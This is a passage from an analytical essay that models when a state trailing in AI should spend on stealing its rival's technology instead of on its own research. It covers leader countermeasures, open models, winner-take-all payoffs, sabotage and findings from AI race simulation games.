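In the basic model, at a decisiveness of 1, a state with less than a third of its rival's resources should put everything into taking. China would be below that threshold if the United States has about five times its computing power. Other measures of the gap give similar or larger ratios. A forum post, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, puts American companies' investment at four to five times that of their Chinese counterparts and adds that Huawei's system is only about half as cost-efficient as American ones. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, four American companies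 plan to spend $650 billion in a single year, about twelve times what Alibaba plans to invest over three years.

China clearly does not follow the strategy that is optimal in the paper's model, and it would be foolish to, because a state with no laboratories or data centres could do nothing with a stolen AI system.

The advice comes from the assumption that everything the leader produces is open to theft and just as useful to the thief. Most of that $650 billion will pay for buildings, chips and power supplies, which nobody can copy. Suppose instead that the trailing state can take and use only part of the leader's output, and that its own research is safe because the leader has little interest in it. With resources of 500 and 100, and the rest of the basic model unchanged, the best budgets are:

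| Part of the leader's output that the trailing state can take and use | Leader's effort | Trailing state's effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 138 | 85 |
| 50% | 68 | 53 |
| 20% | 26 | 24 |
| 5% | 6 | 6 |

Nobody has measured this factor for AI, but it can change the recommended share of the budget for theft from 85% to 6%, even if the trailing state is equally far behind. Knowing that a rival has five times the resources is therefore not enough to work out how much to spend on theft.

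The extreme advice discredits the premise that stolen technology is worth more than the research a state gives up for it. The premise may well be true for the first hundred engineers a state moves out of research, but it is false for the last hundred, because they are the ones who could have made the stolen technology work.

A trailing state should keep building data centres because it needs them to use the technology its spies steal. Existing data centres can't be turned into spies, but that doesn't explain why the state should build more, since it can choose what to buy next year. If stolen technology were always worth more than research, the state should spend that money on spies instead.

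### How the leader responds

A leader that discovers a theft can tighten its security, close accounts, impose sanctions or restrict chips. Take the earlier example of a state that stays 6 months behind, with research that adds 6 months a year and a copying rate of 1. Suppose it moves engineers from research to theft, which lowers its research to 5 months a year and raises its copying rate to 1.5. What happens next depends on the leader:

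| Leader's response | Copying rate | Long-run lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 4.7 months |
| Security undoes half of the increase in copying | 1.25 | 5.6 months |
| Security undoes two thirds of the increase | 1.17 | 6 months |
| Security undoes all of the increase | 1 | 7 months |

If the response undoes more than two thirds of the increase, the trailing state ends up further behind than before, because it has also given up some of its research.

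Strict security can hurt the leader too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that cutting computers off from outside networks and watching staff closely could drive away talented researchers. If the measures in the last row also slowed the leader from 12 months of progress a year to 11, the trailing state's lag would return to its initial 6 months.

The leader's response should count against extra theft only to the extent that the theft provokes it. American chip controls came before the alleged distillation campaigns, so China would have faced them anyway. Once a leader has imposed most of the penalties it can think of, the trailing state has less to lose by stealing more.

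The leader can still close the routes that theft depends on. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, describes three American sources that kept Chinese companies close to the frontier: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in other countries, and the outputs of American models. In November 2026, he writes, the US government and American laboratories moved to block all three at once. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as a result.

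A lag of nine months would be a modest increase from an average of seven. Even if the lag grows, it will be hard to tell how much of the growth comes from the loss of distillation and how much from the loss of chips, because the crackdown affected both in the same month.

Anthropic has published two scenarios for 2028 that differ in whether the United States tightens its chip controls and disrupts distillation. Democracies gain a commanding lead if it does, and China stays close to the frontier if it does not. Anthropic would benefit from both policies, so the scenarios are weak evidence that a leader's response can cancel the gains from theft. They do show that one of the leading companies wanted a much stronger response than the United States had at the time.

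### Cheaper ways to catch up

A trailing state can download open-weight models, read published research, or pay for access to a rival's model. None of this requires spies or provokes sanctions the way theft does.

How much these routes help depends on how far behind the state is. The top American models, which are closed, remain ahead of China's open ones, according to *Two Loops* (2026), a report from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China. If the best open models are about 7 months behind the United States, a state that is 36 months behind can close 29 months of that gap by downloading one, and stealing the leader's newest model would close only the remaining 7.

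China gains much less from using open models because many of the best ones are its own. The technology it lacks is mostly what American laboratories keep closed. The objection that open models make theft unnecessary is therefore strong for nearly every trailing state except China, the one people usually have in mind.

*Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each developer cares about its own position minus that of its best competitor. A developer that releases its model gains from outsiders' improvements, but its competitors can use the model too. It should release the model only if it gains more than its best competitor does.

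For example, suppose the leader is at 100 and the follower at 60. If the follower releases its model, it might gain 5 from outside help, while the leader learns little and gains 2. The gap shrinks from 40 to 37, so the follower should release it. If the leader releases its model, it might also gain 5, but the follower could gain 15. The gap would shrink to 30, so the leader should keep its model closed. A trailing state can therefore expect many open models from other followers and few from the leader.

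Paid access to the leader's AI is a good substitute for theft if the trailing state values capability. A hospital can use a foreign model as well as a domestic one, and the state does not need to own the chips that run it. Paid access is a poor substitute if the state values its rank relative to the leader, because the leader would be unlikely to let a rival's armed forces rely on its models and could end the service at any moment.

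Rented chips have the same weakness, but while they are available they also make domestic research more productive. Under the marginal rule from the lag formula, that is a reason to steal less. If the November restrictions cut off rented chips but leave some opportunities for theft, they will make theft relatively more attractive, even if they slow China down.

### If only the winner gets a prize

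A copy of the leader's technology is useful to a state that finishes second, but in a winner-take-all race second place is worth nothing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study from the research organisation RAND, provide a simple way to see the difference. Two countries race to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first to develop it receives A and the other receives B. If P is a country's chance of being first, its expected payoff, before any shared risks, is:

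P × A + (1 − P) × B

Theft is not one of the actions in the game, but it could raise either P, the trailing state's chance of finishing first, or B, its payoff for finishing second. Suppose A, the payoff for finishing first, is 100 and B is 20. A trailing state that concentrates on research and has a 20% chance of finishing first has an expected payoff of 36. If it moves some people from research to theft, its chance of finishing first might drop to 15%, but second place might be worth 30 because the state can copy what the winner has built. Its expected payoff then rises to 40.5.

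In a winner-take-all race, where B is zero with or without theft, the same move would lower the trailing state's expected payoff from 20 to 15. Theft helps the state in such a race only if it raises the state's chance of finishing first.

Copying alone cannot put a trailing state ahead of a leader that keeps advancing, so the state would have to catch up by theft and then win with its own research. That would be difficult, because a state with a fifth of the leader's computing power would probably fall behind again soon after catching up. Its best hope might be a single theft just before the end of the race. If research gives it no chance of winning, a theft with a small chance of success is better than nothing, but sabotage or an agreement to stop the race might be better still.

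A winner-take-all race therefore weakens the case for steady theft and strengthens the case for desperate measures. It is doubtful that the AI race is winner-take-all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the first state to build AGI could completely dominate the others. If it could not, they argue, the losers might eventually catch up. Second place would then be valuable, and copying from the winner would be one way for a losing state to catch up.

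The value of second place also affects whether states race in the first place. In Abraham and colleagues' game, each country can develop AGI at a normal or an accelerated pace. Acceleration raises its chance of being first but imposes a cost c on both countries, which stands for risks such as losing control of the AI. Let x be the chance that a country at the normal pace is first when its rival accelerates. Both countries will accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did, when:

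(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

With A at 100, B at 20, x at 0.3 and c at 10, the left-hand side is 16 and the countries race. If easy copying raised B to 60, the left-hand side would fall to 8. Neither country would then gain by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint would become stable, though each would still accelerate if it expected the other to. Theft could therefore reduce the pressure to race by making it less important to come first. However, the game treats the two countries as identical, and Abraham and colleagues list second-mover advantages among the changes that could alter their results.

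### Sabotage, war and simulated races

A state that cares about rank can also close the gap by damaging its rival. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, describes the choice facing the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. The possibility of sudden weapons breakthroughs or a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse, while growing risks to both sides can create conditions for cooperation.

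Sabotaging the leader, unlike stealing from it, shrinks a trailing state's lag without giving it better technology. If sabotage delays the leader by three months, anything the trailing state was copying also arrives later. A state that wants AI for its hospitals and factories would therefore choose theft, but one that fears only the leader's army might choose sabotage, which requires no engineers to adapt stolen technology and no chips to run it.

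Katzke and Futerman assume that a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. They argue that an American project to build one would face a dilemma, because rivals could keep pace by stealing from it, but if they couldn't steal, they might attack it before it succeeded.

On this view, theft is partly a substitute for war, and a leading state with perfect security might be in more danger than one whose secrets leak. The argument depends heavily on the assumed military advantage. Katzke and Futerman also write that stolen weights could let rivals close the gap "at minimal cost". They are right about the cost of training, but they leave out the chips and engineers needed to use the weights.

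Their own solution is an agreement not to build superintelligence. They give each state 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets nothing. With these illustrative numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same:

10 × q > 2 × q + 1 × (1 − q), so q > 1/9

where q is the chance that the rival holds back. If both sides believed these payoffs, a trailing state would have little reason to steal superintelligence research, because it would not want to build the thing either.

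People who play out such races in games usually steal. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising between 2020 and 2024, which they describe in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Teams represent the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies, and compete to develop AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events.

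Late in the game, theft often decided the outcome. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in AI research while the other led in "cyber power", a score for a bloc's ability to attack and defend computer networks. The bloc with more cyber power could steal its rival's research, sometimes even when the rival's members had combined their defences. This resembles the pattern in which the less productive side specialises in taking from the other.

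Several teams often finished on the same turn, so the race was less winner-take-all than many players may have expected. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Katzke and Futerman cite these attacks as support for their argument about war, but the evidence comes from players in a game whose designers already worried about races.

Another weakness is that the evidence consists mainly of the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and decided the outcomes of many of the players' actions. They completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 sessions. Dice rolls determined some of the outcomes, so the success rate of theft in the game doesn't indicate how often theft would succeed in the real world.

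The rules also don't make teams choose between research and espionage. On each turn, a team divides its research capacity among AI projects and separately chooses two policy actions, such as a spying operation or a treaty. The players stole often, but each spying operation took up one of the two actions, which they could have used for diplomacy or regulation, and none of their research capacity.
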